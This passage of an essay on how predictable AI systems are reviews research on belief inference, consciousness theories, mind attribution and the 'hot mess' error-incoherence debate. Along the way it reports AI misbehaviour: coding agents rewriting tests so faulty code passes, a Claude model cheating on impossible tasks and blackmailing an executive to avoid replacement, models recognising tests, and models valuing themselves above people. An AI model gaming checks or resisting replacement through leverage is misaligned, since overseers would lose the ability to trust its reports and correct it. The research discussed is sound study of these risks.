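In *Unpredictability of AI* (2019), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy claims to prove that nobody can precisely and consistently predict the specific actions of a system smarter than any human, even if they know its ultimate goals. He argues that a person who could accurately predict the system's decisions could make the same decisions, and so would be as smart as the system, which contradicts the premise that it is smarter than any human. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) repeats the proof.

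The proof shows at most that no unaided person can predict every decision of such a system, though someone might still predict nearly all of them. A beginner can often predict a grandmaster's reply when there is only one legal move, without being as good at chess. The proof also depends on inferring that someone who can predict the system's decisions is as smart as the system, which doesn't follow if the person has help. Someone with a second copy of the system could run it on the same input and see its decision without understanding it.

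Yampolskiy's claim is about predicting actions, so results could still be forecast accurately, as in Kasparov's game. He also accepts in the 2020 text that statistical predictions can be better than random. The proof doesn't use the system's goals. If it worked, it would apply equally to Scientist AI, because a person who could predict all of its answers would know as much as it does. The argument is therefore a reason not to expect step-by-step forecasts of very capable systems, but it doesn't show that tools are easier to predict than agents.

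### Does treating a language model as a believer work?

The intentional stance works well on chess computers, which have one obvious goal and perfect information about the board. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested part of the stance by checking whether one number, interpreted as a language model's degree of belief, could predict its responses to many different questions about the same case.

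The tests covered three subjects, with 500 cases in each. In the medical cases, the model read a patient's details and judged whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. In the others, it judged whether a certain player in a game of Werewolf was secretly a werewolf, or which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher average result. The model received 16 separate prompts for each case. It had to estimate how likely the event was in three of them, which used different formats, and make a yes-or-no decision in the other 13.

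Most of the decisions came in sets that should have the same answer. One prompt told the model to screen the patient if the probability of disease was at least 20%. Another offered a bet that gained 4 points if the patient had the disease and lost 1 point otherwise. A third treated missing a case as four times as bad as an unnecessary test. A decision-maker who maximises the expected result would say yes to all three if the probability was above 20% and no if it was below. The same three versions also appeared with thresholds of 5%, 10% and 33.3%. A model that puts the chance of disease at 15% should say yes to the six prompts with thresholds of 5% and 10%, and no to the other six.

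The researchers wrote the belief as z, a number between 0 and 1, and modelled each decision as:

P(yes) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(α + β × ln(z / (1 − z)))))

α sets the level of belief at which the model switches from no to yes, and β, which must be positive, sets how sharply it switches. They estimated α and β for each prompt from one group of cases. For each new case, they inferred z from the three likelihood answers and used it to predict the 13 decisions. They also inferred z from the 13 decisions and used it to predict the three likelihood answers.

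They scored the predictions by concordance, which extends AUROC to answers with more than two possible values. Concordance was between 0.8 and 0.95 for the most capable of the nine models and much lower for the weak ones. Allowing two hidden numbers instead of one brought no detectable improvement.

The method also worked on new kinds of question for the best models. Smolin and Wilder fitted the formula on two subjects and two ways of presenting the decision, and its predictions for these models stayed accurate on the remaining subject and presentation. Its predictions for weak models became much less accurate. Weak models also responded differently to equivalent prompts, often needing a higher probability to accept a bet than to make the same decision in another form. A forecaster who assumed they were rational would have got many of those decisions wrong.

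For the best models, a single stated probability had over 90% of the predictive power of all the other responses combined. This is more encouraging than Blandfort and Pawar's finding that models describe their own habits poorly. The two results are compatible because a model can usefully estimate a patient's risk without being able to describe how it usually behaves.

However, part of the belief depends on the particular run. In a separate experiment, two models each reasoned about a case five times and gave a probability five times after each piece of reasoning. About half the variation in a model's answers to a given case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. Asking the running copy of an agent for its estimate is therefore generally a better way to predict what it will do next than asking a fresh copy.

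The study covers only single decisions and questions with two possible states of the world, such as diseased or healthy. It tests whether models act as if they hold beliefs, and Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could believe every result and still deny that the models have any. The study also reveals little about goals, because most of the decision prompts specified the model's goal. Predicting a decision is also different from predicting whether it is right. If a model acts as if it were sure that a sick patient is healthy, one inferred belief could correctly predict all 16 responses even if every response is a mistake.

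### Outcomes and means

Whether goals make a system easier to predict therefore depends on what someone wants to predict. Suppose a coding agent's goal is to make a program's tests pass. It succeeds on 95% of jobs. On 75% it repairs the program, and on 20% it rewrites the tests so that the faulty program passes. Anyone who knows the goal and the success rate can forecast a pass every time and be right on 95% of jobs. Forecasting a 95% chance of a pass on every job has a Brier score of 0.0475, where lower is better. If nothing about a job indicates which method the agent will use, the best forecast is a 20% chance of tampering with the tests on every job, which has a Brier score of 0.16 (0.2 × 0.8).

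Anyone could predict that a program that has no goals and only lists suspicious lines of code would never tamper with the tests. It would be much harder to predict whether the code will end up working, because that depends on what a programmer does with the list.

The company can also keep the agent but limit what it can do, for example by making the test files read-only. The agent then can't tamper with the tests, so tampering is trivial to forecast. If the agent still repairs the program on 75% of jobs and fails on the rest, forecasts of whether the tests will pass get worse, with a Brier score of about 0.19. But a pass now means that the agent has repaired the program, at least as far as the tests can detect, whereas about one pass in five previously came from rewritten tests.

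## Does a lack of inner experience make a system easier to anticipate?

People who expect machines to be predictable sometimes cite their lack of goals or feelings. A machine that feels nothing can't get bored, take offence or lose its temper. Inner experience, which philosophers call phenomenal consciousness, means there is something it is like to be the system, as there is something it is like to have a headache. Whether a lack of experience would make a system easier to predict depends on what experience contributes to behaviour, if anything, and theories of consciousness disagree about that.

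### Experience, goals, emotion-like states and self-reports

People easily confuse inner experience with agency, with emotion-like internal states and with what a system reports about itself. A chess program pursues a win, but hardly anyone thinks it feels anything when it loses. A one-line program that prints "I am in pain" reports a feeling, though it has no goals and presumably no pain. Someone half asleep in a warm bath may feel the warmth without wanting anything, being in any particular mood or telling anyone about it.

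A language model can have an emotion-like state just because it is processing a story. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) describes a search for such states in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Researchers had the model write short stories about characters experiencing each of 171 emotions, then ran the stories back through it and recorded its activations. Each emotion had its own activation pattern. The "afraid" pattern, for example, is strongest in passages about fear, even if the frightened person is a character and the model outputs nothing about itself.

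These patterns also affect what the model does. The researchers gave it programming tasks whose tests no honest solution could pass. The "desperate" pattern grew stronger after each failure and peaked when the model considered cheating. When the researchers strengthened the pattern, the model cheated more, sometimes with calm, methodical reasoning that showed no sign of desperation. In another test, an early version of the model learned that it was about to be replaced and that the executive in charge was having an affair. It blackmailed the executive in 22% of runs, and strengthening "desperate" raised that rate. A moderate increase in "anger" also led to more blackmail, but a large one led the model to tell the whole company about the affair, which destroyed its leverage.

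Anthropic doesn't claim that the model feels anything in these states, and a forecaster doesn't need to know whether it does, because repeated failure can change the model's behaviour either way. The states mostly reflect whatever emotion is relevant to the text at hand, so they are not much like lasting moods.

### If experience has no effect on behaviour

Epiphenomenalism is the view that physical processes cause experience but experience causes nothing. On this view, when someone pulls their hand off a hot stove, signals in the nervous system cause both the movement and the pain, and the pain doesn't cause the movement.

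The philosopher David Chalmers is known for a related thought experiment about zombies, which are physically identical to people but have no inner experience. If a zombie touched the stove, it would pull its hand away, swear and complain about the pain, exactly as a person would. Chalmers uses the possibility of zombies to argue that consciousness is something beyond the physical facts, but many philosophers deny that zombies are possible.

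A philosophical zombie, which behaves exactly like its conscious twin but has no inner experience, would be no easier to anticipate than the twin. Zhou and colleagues' formula for unpredictability depends on what a system does and what the predictor knows, and both are the same for the zombie and its twin. If the best forecast of the twin's behaviour gets a Brier score of 0.21, the same forecast of the zombie's behaviour also gets 0.21.

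An epiphenomenalist could reply that experience, though it causes nothing, might still be a useful clue. If only certain processes produce experience, a forecaster who learned that a system has none would know that those processes are missing. But nobody can observe another system's experience directly, so the forecaster would have to infer its absence from the system's workings or behaviour, and could have based the forecast on those in the first place.

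### If experience is a process in the system

Functionalists hold that a system has experiences if it runs the right kind of process, whatever it is made of. If they are right, a system without experience lacks that process, and researchers can test whether systems that lack it are easier to predict. The few relevant experiments suggest that such systems are, if anything, harder to predict.

Attention schema theory, which the neuroscientist Michael Graziano helped to develop, proposes that the brain keeps a simplified model of its own attention, called an attention schema. *Computational characterization of the role of an attention schema* (2024) summarises the theory's claim that the content of awareness draws on the information in this model.

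In *Testing Components of the Attention Schema Theory in Artificial Neural Networks*, Farrell, Ziman and Graziano (2024) trained small networks to sort pictures, for example by separating golf balls from garbage trucks. Some of the networks also had to predict their own attention, meaning how much weight they gave to each part of the picture. Another network, the observer, had to tell a sorting network's real attention patterns from scrambled ones. Guessing would be right half the time.

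| | Observer has a schema | Observer has no schema |
|---|---|---|
| Observed network has a schema | 80.9% | 70.6% |
| Observed network has no schema | 54.6% | 52.8% |

Giving the observed network a schema helped much more than giving one to the observer. So adding the process that this theory links to awareness made a network easier for others to interpret.

Premakumar, Vaiana and colleagues (2024), in *Unexpected Benefits of Self-Modeling in Neural Systems*, offer a possible explanation. They trained networks to classify handwritten digits, photographs or film reviews while also predicting some of their own activations. Training minimised this total:

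L = w_c × L_c + (w_s / n) × (â − a)²

L_c is the penalty for classification errors, a is a list of n activations, and â is the network's prediction of them. The weights w_c and w_s set how much each task matters. Training can shrink the second term by improving the prediction or by making the activations easier to predict. The networks became simpler on two measures of complexity, generally more so when w_s was larger. Premakumar and colleagues suggest that this would also make a network easier for others to predict, but they measured the networks' complexity, not how well others could predict them.

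The results in the table may have a simpler explanation. The schema networks contained an extra component that switched some attention scores off completely, so their patterns had more zeros than those of the ordinary networks, which may have made scrambling easier to spot. Farrell and colleagues checked that the schema networks weren't better at learning a second task in general, but that check doesn't account for the extra zeros.

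They also ran a test closer to predicting behaviour, in which two networks coloured a picture together and both lost points if they chose the same pixels on the same turn. Pairs in which both networks had schemas earned an average reward of 2.04, mixed pairs 1.91 and pairs without schemas 1.76. In the mixed pairs, the network without a schema learned to colour more and more pixels, which the researchers interpret as a sign that its partner had become predictable. But the partner was also colouring very few pixels, which makes overlaps easier to avoid.

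According to global workspace theory, information instead becomes conscious when it enters a shared store that many specialised parts of the brain can use. The philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that if this theory is correct, either agents built on language models are already conscious or developers could easily make them so.

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, report that Claude models have a small set of internal representations that perform several functions of a global workspace. They take no position on whether the models have experiences, which Dehaene and Naccache (2026) discuss in a commentary, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* When Gurnee's team suppressed these representations, the model still wrote fluently but struggled with complex reasoning that it had to do internally. A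 system without a workspace might therefore be easier to forecast on such tasks, because people could expect it to fail.

On other tasks, the workspace may help the forecaster. The team's method turns the workspace's representations into a list of words the model is disposed to produce, even if they never appear in its answer. During safety tests, the lists included words such as "leverage", and "fake" when the model had apparently recognised that it was being tested. In a system without a workspace, the same warning signs might be spread across its activations and harder to find.

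All of this evidence concerns particular processes, and researchers can look for those without deciding whether either theory of consciousness is true.

### If experience does something computation can't

Experience might instead have effects that no computation can reproduce. A computer without experience would then be unable to do some things that people do. Anyone who knew what those things were could reliably predict that the computer would fail at them.

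A system without inner experience can still do everything a computer can do, and we would need some reason to think that this is simple before concluding that the system is easier to anticipate. Hash functions and Langton's ant are hard to predict, and almost nobody thinks either has experiences.

A lack of inner experience might make behaviour less regular. Suppose, with invented figures, that pain makes people drop a hot pan 99% of the time. A robot that feels no pain compares the damage to its hand with the mess on the floor, and drops the pan 60% of the time, with no pattern that an onlooker can see. A forecaster who always predicted the average rate would get a Brier score of about 0.01 for the people and 0.24 for the robot, where lower is better. Pain, hunger and fear make people predictable in many situations, and a forecaster would have to find out what, if anything, has a similar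 effect on a machine.

### Imagining oneself in the machine's place

People have a lifetime of practice predicting other people, and some of that skill may not transfer to machines. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation*, Robert Gordon and Jane Heal introduced simulation theory in 1986, and Alvin Goldman and others developed it. The theory holds that people predict others by using their own minds as a model. To guess whether a friend who has missed a train will take a taxi, you imagine missing it yourself with the friend's budget and appointment, decide what to do, and predict that the friend will decide the same. You may also adjust for differences you know about, such as skill.

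The rival view is that people rely on an unspoken theory of how beliefs and desires lead to actions. Metapsychology's review of Goldman's *Simulating Minds* compares the two views to two ways of checking whether a bridge is strong enough. An engineer can calculate the answer from the laws of physics or test a scale model in a wind tunnel.

Imagining yourself in a system's place helps you predict what it will do only if it responds as you would. A language model writes like a person because it learned from text that people wrote, but it produces its answers in a very different way. A user who imagines hearing the same question in different words will expect to give the same answer, yet many of the agents in Rabanser and colleagues' tests did noticeably worse when the wording changed. You usually know what to adjust for when predicting a friend, but a chatbot's fluent replies give little hint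 that any adjustment is needed.

Imagining yourself in a system's place is a poor way to predict it when it is built differently from you, whether or not it has experiences. The method would work just as well on your friend's zombie twin, a physical duplicate with no inner experience, as on your friend. Few people could use it to predict an octopus's next move, even though an octopus may well have experiences, because its body is so different from ours.

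People can predict a system from knowledge instead of imagination, as meteorologists do when they forecast storms. Neither trained assessment nor the intentional stance requires the system to have feelings. But assessors need a long record of the system's behavior, and the intentional stance works only if the system acts rationally. A new chatbot user often has neither a long record nor a rational system, and may fall back on imagination.

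Anthropic argues that reasoning about models in human terms is sometimes useful, because developers train them to play a character whose traits come from human writing. A tester who wonders what a desperate employee might do could well think of checking whether the model cheats under pressure, but would have to run the test to find out whether it does. The company also warns against taking a model's expressions of emotion at face value.

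### Unpredictable machines seem to have more of a mind

A machine's predictability may be what makes it seem mindless, rather than a result of its lacking a mind. In *Making Sense by Making Sentient*, Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues (2010) found across six studies that people credit machines with more of a mind when the machines are unpredictable. Their explanation is that people want to understand and control their surroundings, and that they know human minds better than they know gadgets.

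The researchers began with two surveys of undergraduates. Among 49 students, those whose computers malfunctioned more often were more likely to feel that the computer had "a mind of its own" (a correlation of 0.52). Among another 63, those with more malfunctions were more likely to see the computer as having beliefs and desires (a correlation of 0.34). These correlations might have arisen because students who knew less about computers had both more problems and more fanciful ideas about them, so the researchers turned to experiments.

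In one of them, 32 people read descriptions of 30 gadgets, including Clocky, an alarm clock on wheels. Some people read that they could program Clocky either to run away or to jump on them when they pressed snooze, and others read that it would do one or the other. In the next experiment, 23 people rated similar gadgets in a brain scanner. In another, 55 visitors to a Chicago museum each asked a robot called Asimo ten yes-or-no questions. Its answers were random, but for some visitors they were evenly split between yes and no, and for others eight of the ten were the same. The table gives the average ratings for having a mind.

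| Experiment | Unpredictable | Predictable | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gadgets, written descriptions | 2.02 | 1.69 | 1 to 7 |
| Gadgets, in the scanner | 2.73 | 1.58 | 1 to 5 |
| Asimo | 1.87 | 1.57 (mostly yes), 1.26 (mostly no) | 1 to 5 |

Scans showed more activity for the unpredictable gadgets in a region at the front of the brain that people use when they think about other minds. That region also handles rewards and prediction errors, among other things, so the scans are only supporting evidence.

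Because most of the ratings are near the bottom of their scales, few participants can have seriously believed that an alarm clock was conscious. The difference between the Asimo that answered yes and no equally often and the one that mostly answered yes could also have been due to chance. The gadget descriptions varied both the gadget's predictability and its owner's control over it, so a clock that its owner can't program may seem to have a mind because it acts on its own rather than because its behaviour is hard to predict.

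Waytz and colleagues asked 39 people whether predictable or unpredictable movement was more typical of a human, to check whether people simply associate unpredictability with humans, and 24 chose predictable movement. Wanting to predict a machine also led people to attribute more of a mind to it. In a study of 63 people who watched videos of a household robot, some were paid $1 each time they correctly guessed what it would do next. Those who guessed rated its mind at 2.20 out of 7, compared with 1.65 among those who only watched, although both groups saw the robot do the same things.

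People tend to see less of a mind in machines that behave predictably. This could make the claim that mindless machines are predictable feel true whether or not it is. Ratings of a machine's mind measure how the machine seems to people. A machine could have experiences or lack them however predictably it behaves.

### Does crediting a machine with a mind improve predictions?

In the last study, 42 people watched videos of a puppy, a sociable robot, Clocky and some moving shapes. They were told to think of two of these as having human qualities and to describe the other two objectively, as a behaviourist would. They felt they understood and could predict the humanised ones better, by about a quarter of a standard deviation.

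Waytz and colleagues measured only how predictable the things felt. They also collected actual predictions of the household robot's behaviour, but only from the people they paid, so there was no comparison group. The Asimo experiment shows how much the feeling of predictability can differ from accuracy. Someone who knew the proportion of yes answers and used it as the probability of a yes every time would get a Brier score of 0.25 for the evenly split robot and 0.16 for the other two. Because the answers were random, thinking about what Asimo wanted could not have improved those scores.

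Later writers often assume that attributing a mind to a machine helps people predict it. Harris (2020) argues that when a machine malfunctions, treating it as having a mind lets people predict what it will do next and so regain control. *Mental state attribution to educational robots* (2023), a study of primary school children, also describes attributing mental states to robots as a framework for predicting them, but it found only that children who had interacted with the robots attributed more mental qualities to them. *Folk-ontological stances toward robots and psychological human likeness* (2024) cites researchers who call the effect of such attributions on how people interact with robots one of the grand challenges of social robotics. The evidence that attributing mental states makes predictions more accurate is therefore much weaker than the evidence that it makes people feel more confident.

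Misplaced confidence in chatbots could do harm. According to a paper in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), people who credit AI systems with mental states may rely too much on their advice. Chatbots also tend to agree with their users, and a user who takes this agreement for the considered opinion of someone who understands them has less reason to check it.

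Researchers could test this directly with a fairly simple experiment. They could show people a chatbot's past successes and failures, ask half of them to think about what it wants and believes and the other half to look for patterns, and then compare the Brier scores of the two groups' predictions about how it will do on new tasks.

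## Does rising capability make behaviour less predictable?

More capable AI systems complete harder tasks and fail less often, but their remaining failures may be harder to foresee. Some researchers expect more intelligent systems to behave less consistently, while others have found that larger models are more consistent. Much of the disagreement arises because they measured different things.

### The hot mess conjecture

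Many arguments about the dangers of very capable AI assume that it would pursue one goal single-mindedly. Sohl-Dickstein (2023) doubted this and proposed the "hot mess theory of intelligence", which holds that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently. Behaviour is coherent in this sense if a single fixed goal can explain it. For example, people are apparently the smartest creatures on the planet, yet they change their goals and sabotage their own plans. Sohl-Dickstein also observed that when a language model behaves unexpectedly, it is almost never pursuing a clear goal of its own. Its behaviour is usually just poorly conceived, and it depends on details such as the wording of the prompt or the random seed.

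Fourteen colleagues with research backgrounds in neuroscience or machine learning took part in a survey to test the idea. Some of them listed 60 well-known people, other organisms, organisations and machine-learning models. Five participants then ranked all 60 by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. None of them knew the hypothesis. Within each group (living creatures, organisations and machine-learning models), those ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent.

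The survey measured impressions, and the raters mostly agreed about intelligence but disagreed widely about coherence. Sohl-Dickstein calls the results suggestive and offers another explanation. Crows may be as coherent as sea anemones, but people may understand fewer of a crow's actions because crows are smarter. If so, a crow is still less predictable to people, though its goals may be perfectly consistent.

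Incoherent behaviour may also be easier to anticipate in one respect. Sohl-Dickstein argues that it would be obvious at every stage of development, whereas a system with a consistent but hidden goal might seem cooperative until that goal conflicted with what people wanted. Testers can measure how often an erratic system goes wrong, even though they can't predict what it will do on its next attempt.

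An erratic system can still be harmful. Sohl-Dickstein estimates a system's effective capability as roughly its total capability multiplied by the fraction it applies coherently. If total capability grows tenfold and that fraction halves, effective capability still grows fivefold. In *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, Jakub suggests asking how much influence a system has on its surroundings instead of how coherent it is.

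### Measuring bias and variance

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, replaced impressions with measurements. Sohl-Dickstein is one of the authors. They divided each model's error into two parts:

Error = Bias² + Variance

Error-incoherence = Variance / Error

Bias is the part of the error that is the same on every attempt, and variance is the part that changes between attempts. To get one figure for a set of questions, the researchers divided the total variance by the total error.

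The calculation is simplest for programming tasks, where a model's code either passes or fails each test. If the code passes a test in a share p of runs, the error is 1 − p, bias² is (1 − p)² and variance is p(1 − p). For a test that the code passes in 24 of 30 runs, the error is 0.20, bias² is 0.04 and variance is 0.16, so error-incoherence is 80%. For a test that it never passes, all the error is bias and error-incoherence is 0%. Across many tests, error-incoherence is roughly the chance that a randomly chosen failure would have been a pass on another run.

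By the same arithmetic, of the two assistants that are each right 70% of the time, the one that fails on every long table has no variance, so its error-incoherence is 0%. The one that fails at random has a variance of 0.21 and an error-incoherence of 70%. Its variance equals the best Brier score anyone can get when forecasting its success. Variance therefore limits how well anyone can forecast from the request alone, but error-incoherence also depends on bias.

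For multiple-choice questions, the main measure uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another:

Bias² = D(y ‖ f̄)

Variance = the average, over attempts, of D(f̄ ‖ f)

Here y gives the correct answer a probability of 1, f is the set of probabilities from one attempt, and f̄ is a kind of average over all attempts. A version based on the Brier score gave similar results.

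The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Qwen3, a family of open models with up to 32 billion parameters. The tasks included difficult science questions (GPQA), general knowledge questions (MMLU), 500 software repairs (SWE-bench Verified) and questions about safety, such as how the model would respond to being disconnected. Each model attempted each question at least 30 times. On GPQA and MMLU, they put ten different sets of example questions before each question and ran three attempts with each set. The variance therefore includes the effects of both the examples and random sampling.

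### Longer reasoning and less consistent errors

The clearest result was that error-incoherence rose as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. This held for every frontier model and type of task tested. On one question about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 switched between the two answer options on almost every attempt.

Some commenters on RobertM's *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* (2026), a critical post on the forum LessWrong, considered this result trivial because models make more mistakes on harder tasks. But variance doesn't necessarily account for a larger share of the error when a model makes more mistakes. If a task is far beyond a model's ability, the model may fail in the same way every time, in which case all of the error is bias.

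Difficulty could still explain part of the result, since models reason for longer on harder questions. Hägele and colleagues therefore split the attempts at each question into a shorter and a longer half. Error-incoherence was much higher in the longer half, although accuracy was similar. But when they gave models a larger reasoning budget, accuracy improved and error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. So longer reasoning doesn't always make errors less consistent. An unusually long attempt may instead mean that the model hasn't found a clear route to an answer, though the researchers did not test for a mechanism.

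*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that long attempts would produce more varied answers whichever model was reasoning, because on many questions a short argument can plausibly support only one or two of the options, while a long argument can support more. Whatever its cause, the correlation between length and variation is useful to a forecaster, because an unusually long attempt is a reason to run the question again, although this warning comes only after the model has finished the attempt.

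*The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* suggests that agents fail mainly because information from early in a task loses its influence as the task goes on. It proposes repeating the relevant information just before the decisive step and checking whether the failure disappears. Nobody has reported running this test on the paper's data. If the suggestion is right, developers could partly foresee these failures by checking how far back the crucial instruction is.

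Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and found that averaging E answers divided the variance by about E and left the bias unchanged. If bias² were 0.04 and variance 0.06, averaging six answers would cut the variance to 0.01 and error-incoherence, the share of error due to variance, from 60% to 20%. This works for answering questions, but an agent can't average several attempts at an action such as sending an email.

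### Larger models on easy and hard questions

The researchers compared Qwen3 models of different sizes on MMLU questions, grouped by how long the largest model reasoned about them. Larger models made fewer errors in every group, and their errors on the easiest questions were also more consistent. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed level or rose with size, though the trend was noisy.

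Bias fell at a similar rate in all the groups as the models grew, but variance fell more slowly on hard questions. To illustrate with invented exponents, suppose that bias² is proportional to N^(−0.5) and variance to N^(−0.2), where N is the number of parameters. If a model has a bias² of 0.30 and a variance of 0.10, a model ten times larger will have a bias² of about 0.095 and a variance of about 0.063. Both have fallen, but error-incoherence has risen from 25% to 40%. The paper reports this pattern for the hardest questions.

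Results for two other families, Gemma3 and Llama3, were broadly similar, except that error-incoherence didn't rise for Llama3 on the hardest MMLU questions. RobertM points out that error-incoherence fell as Gemma3 models got larger in four of the five groups, and thinks the rises for Qwen3 look like noise. In the paper's regression, reasoning length predicted error-incoherence much better than model size did.

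Errors in the answer keys may explain some of the improvement on easy questions. The paper assumes the answer keys are all correct, so if a strong model gives the right answer every time and the key is wrong, the calculation counts this as a perfectly consistent error. Such cases would make up a larger share of a strong model's errors than a weak model's, because a strong model makes few real ones.

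### Small models trained to imitate an optimiser

Hägele and colleagues also trained their own transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, to imitate a program that searches for the lowest point of a bowl-shaped mathematical function. The models had between 47,000 and 5 million parameters and learned to predict the program's next step from its current position, with both written as strings of digits. Each model then took 2,048 steps from each of 4,096 starting points, following its own predictions.

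Larger models ended closer to the lowest point, but bias fell much faster than variance as size increased, so error-incoherence rose. The researchers conclude that models learn the right objective sooner than they learn to pursue it reliably over many steps. RobertM replies that the small models missed the target because they lacked ability, so their failures are little evidence of whether a capable system would pursue the wrong goal.

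This variance also differs from that in the other experiments. The models always chose the most likely token, so each starting point led to one fixed path, and the variance seems to come from differences between starting points. Anyone with a copy of the model could predict every path exactly by running it.

### When error-incoherence rises but variance falls

Suppose a company replaces an old model with a new one and tests both on the same 100 tasks. The old model always succeeds on 40 tasks, always fails on 20 and has a 50% chance of success on the other 40. The new model always succeeds on 75 and has a 60% chance of success on the other 25. The last two rows of the table are for a forecaster who knows each model's success rate on every task.

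| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Error | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Bias² | 0.30 | 0.04 |
| Variance | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Error-incoherence | 25% | 60% |
| Best Brier score | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| AUROC | 0.92 | 0.92 |

Error-incoherence more than doubles, although variance falls by 40%. The new model is more predictable than the old one by the Brier score, but equally predictable by AUROC.

The new model's higher error-incoherence still reflects a real change. Half of the old model's 40 expected failures are on tasks where it always fails, so the forecaster can predict those with certainty. The new model has only ten expected failures, but all of them are on tasks where it usually succeeds. A company that withheld every task likely to fail would withhold 20 from the old model and none from the new one. Retrying works better with the new model, because a second attempt would succeed after 60% of its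 failures, compared with 25% of the old model's.

### What the critics dispute

RobertM objected that high error-incoherence is not reassuring, because a model could score high with very little variance or bias and still pursue harmful goals. A broken model that always gives the same answer would count as perfectly coherent. One of the paper's authors accepted the point about the broken model and replied that the measure describes what errors look like, not how often they occur.

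Much of the trouble came from the original paper's name for the measure, "incoherence", which readers took to mean confused reasoning or an inability to stick to a plan. In another reply, Hägele and colleagues suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise description of what they had studied. In their revised blog post, they use "error incoherence", call its relationship with model intelligence inconsistent, and describe the effect of task length as their most robust finding.

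RobertM also considers the claim about size to be selective, because error-incoherence stayed level or fell with size in most of the experiments. The author replied that it rose in two of three settings, but those two are Sohl-Dickstein's survey and the small transformers. The results were mixed in the only setting that measured real language models.

Another limitation is that bias can only be measured against a known target, such as a correct answer or a passing test. The researchers believe their tasks rewarded roughly the right thing, and they expect a different result when training rewards the wrong thing. For example, if developers reward a coding agent for passing tests, it may learn to edit the tests more reliably as it improves. Its remaining errors would be very consistent when measured against what the developers want, so error-incoherence would fall as capability rose.

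The two sides also disagree about deceptive systems. The author argues that a system with a hidden goal would fail consistently, so its errors would count as bias. RobertM replies that such a system would seem friendly while being measured. Both can be true, because if a system behaves well throughout a test, researchers have no harmful errors to divide into bias and variance.

Variation isn't always a fault. One commenter notes that the best strategy in some games is to choose at random. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a consistent player is easy to beat.

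Another reason for caution is that the research took place in the summer of 2025, and current systems are much more capable than the models it studied. The author defends extrapolation because trends measured in small systems have often held for larger ones. That argument is reasonable where there is a clear trend, as with reasoning length, but the results for model size show no clear trend.

### Agents tested in 2026

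No replication with 2026 models seems to have been published yet, but some studies of newer agents address related questions. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) analysed 1,140 runs by six models on 19 tasks. The agents usually chose the same tools in the same order but varied the inputs they gave them. Runs with more consistent tool choices were more likely to succeed, but variation in the inputs was not significantly related to success. Consistency depended more on how clearly the task was specified than on which model performed it.

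*LiveClawBench* (2026), a benchmark for assistants that work across several applications, looked at why the same model scores well on some cases and badly on others. For strong models, including GPT-5.5, the type of application explained 9.6% of the variation and the complexity of the task explained 18.6%. An email task may only require drafting a message, or it may require the agent to resolve calendar conflicts and recover from corrupted data. So knowing that a task involves email doesn't help much in predicting whether a strong agent will succeed. Knowing the task's complexity helps more, but the two together leave over 70% of the variation unexplained.

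### More consistent preferences in larger models

The strongest evidence against the hot mess conjecture concerns preferences. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) found that preferences sampled independently from a language model are surprisingly consistent with one another, and more so in larger models. The paper describes these preferences with utility functions, which give each possible outcome a number such that the agent prefers the outcome with the higher number. If a model's choices fit such a function exactly, a forecaster who knows the numbers for 20 outcomes can predict its choice in all 190 pairs.

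Mazeika and colleagues report some undesirable preferences, including cases in which models valued themselves above people. A preference like that could make a model both easier to predict and more dangerous.

This finding is compatible with the results on error-incoherence. A model can have consistent preferences between outcomes and still make inconsistent mistakes on difficult problems. Even Sonnet 4's changing answers about being disconnected could fit a utility function that values the two options nearly equally.

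Even a model with consistent preferences may be hard to predict. It may choose one thing from a list of hypothetical outcomes and do another when it has tools and a job to finish. Blandfort and Pawar found that models predict their own behaviour poorly, which is a reason not to rely on what they say about themselves. Consistent choices also don't imply a single overriding goal. A commenter on RobertM's post argues that people keep taking up new projects that needn't serve a grand purpose, and the same could be true of AI systems.

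### Which findings actually conflict

The table includes two studies from earlier sections, by Rabanser and colleagues and by Smolin and Wilder.

| Study | Quantity measured | As capability or size increases |
|---|---|---|
| Sohl-Dickstein | People's impressions of how well one goal explains behaviour | Falls |
| Hägele and colleagues | Share of error that varies between attempts | Mostly falls on easy questions, often level or rising on hard ones |
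| Mazeika and colleagues | How well a model's stated preferences fit together | Rises |
| Smolin and Wilder | How well one inferred belief predicts a model's decisions | Rises |
| Rabanser and colleagues | Whether repeated runs have the same result | Little change, with smaller models often as consistent as larger ones |

All five results could be true of the same models. As a model improves, its preferences and beliefs may become more consistent while its errors on hard tasks become less consistent. Only Sohl-Dickstein's survey and *Utility Engineering* directly disagree, about whether a consistent set of goals describes more capable models better or worse. The survey relies on people's impressions of models from 2023 or earlier, and *Utility Engineering* relies on models' choices between outcomes. A better test would be to check whether a model's stated preferences predict what it does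 as an agent.

### How improvement makes a task easier to forecast

If a model succeeds at a task with probability p, the best expected Brier score for forecasting its success is p(1 − p), which is worst when the model succeeds half the time. As a model learns a task it could never do before, its success therefore becomes harder to forecast at first and then easier.

*Beyond pass@1* (2026), which proposes a framework for measuring reliability on long tasks, describes the same pattern for task length. If each step has the same small chance of error, short tasks nearly always succeed and very long ones nearly always fail, so the outcome is most uncertain for tasks of intermediate length. The paper predicts that errors will add more uncertainty in practice because an agent that becomes confused tends to stay confused.

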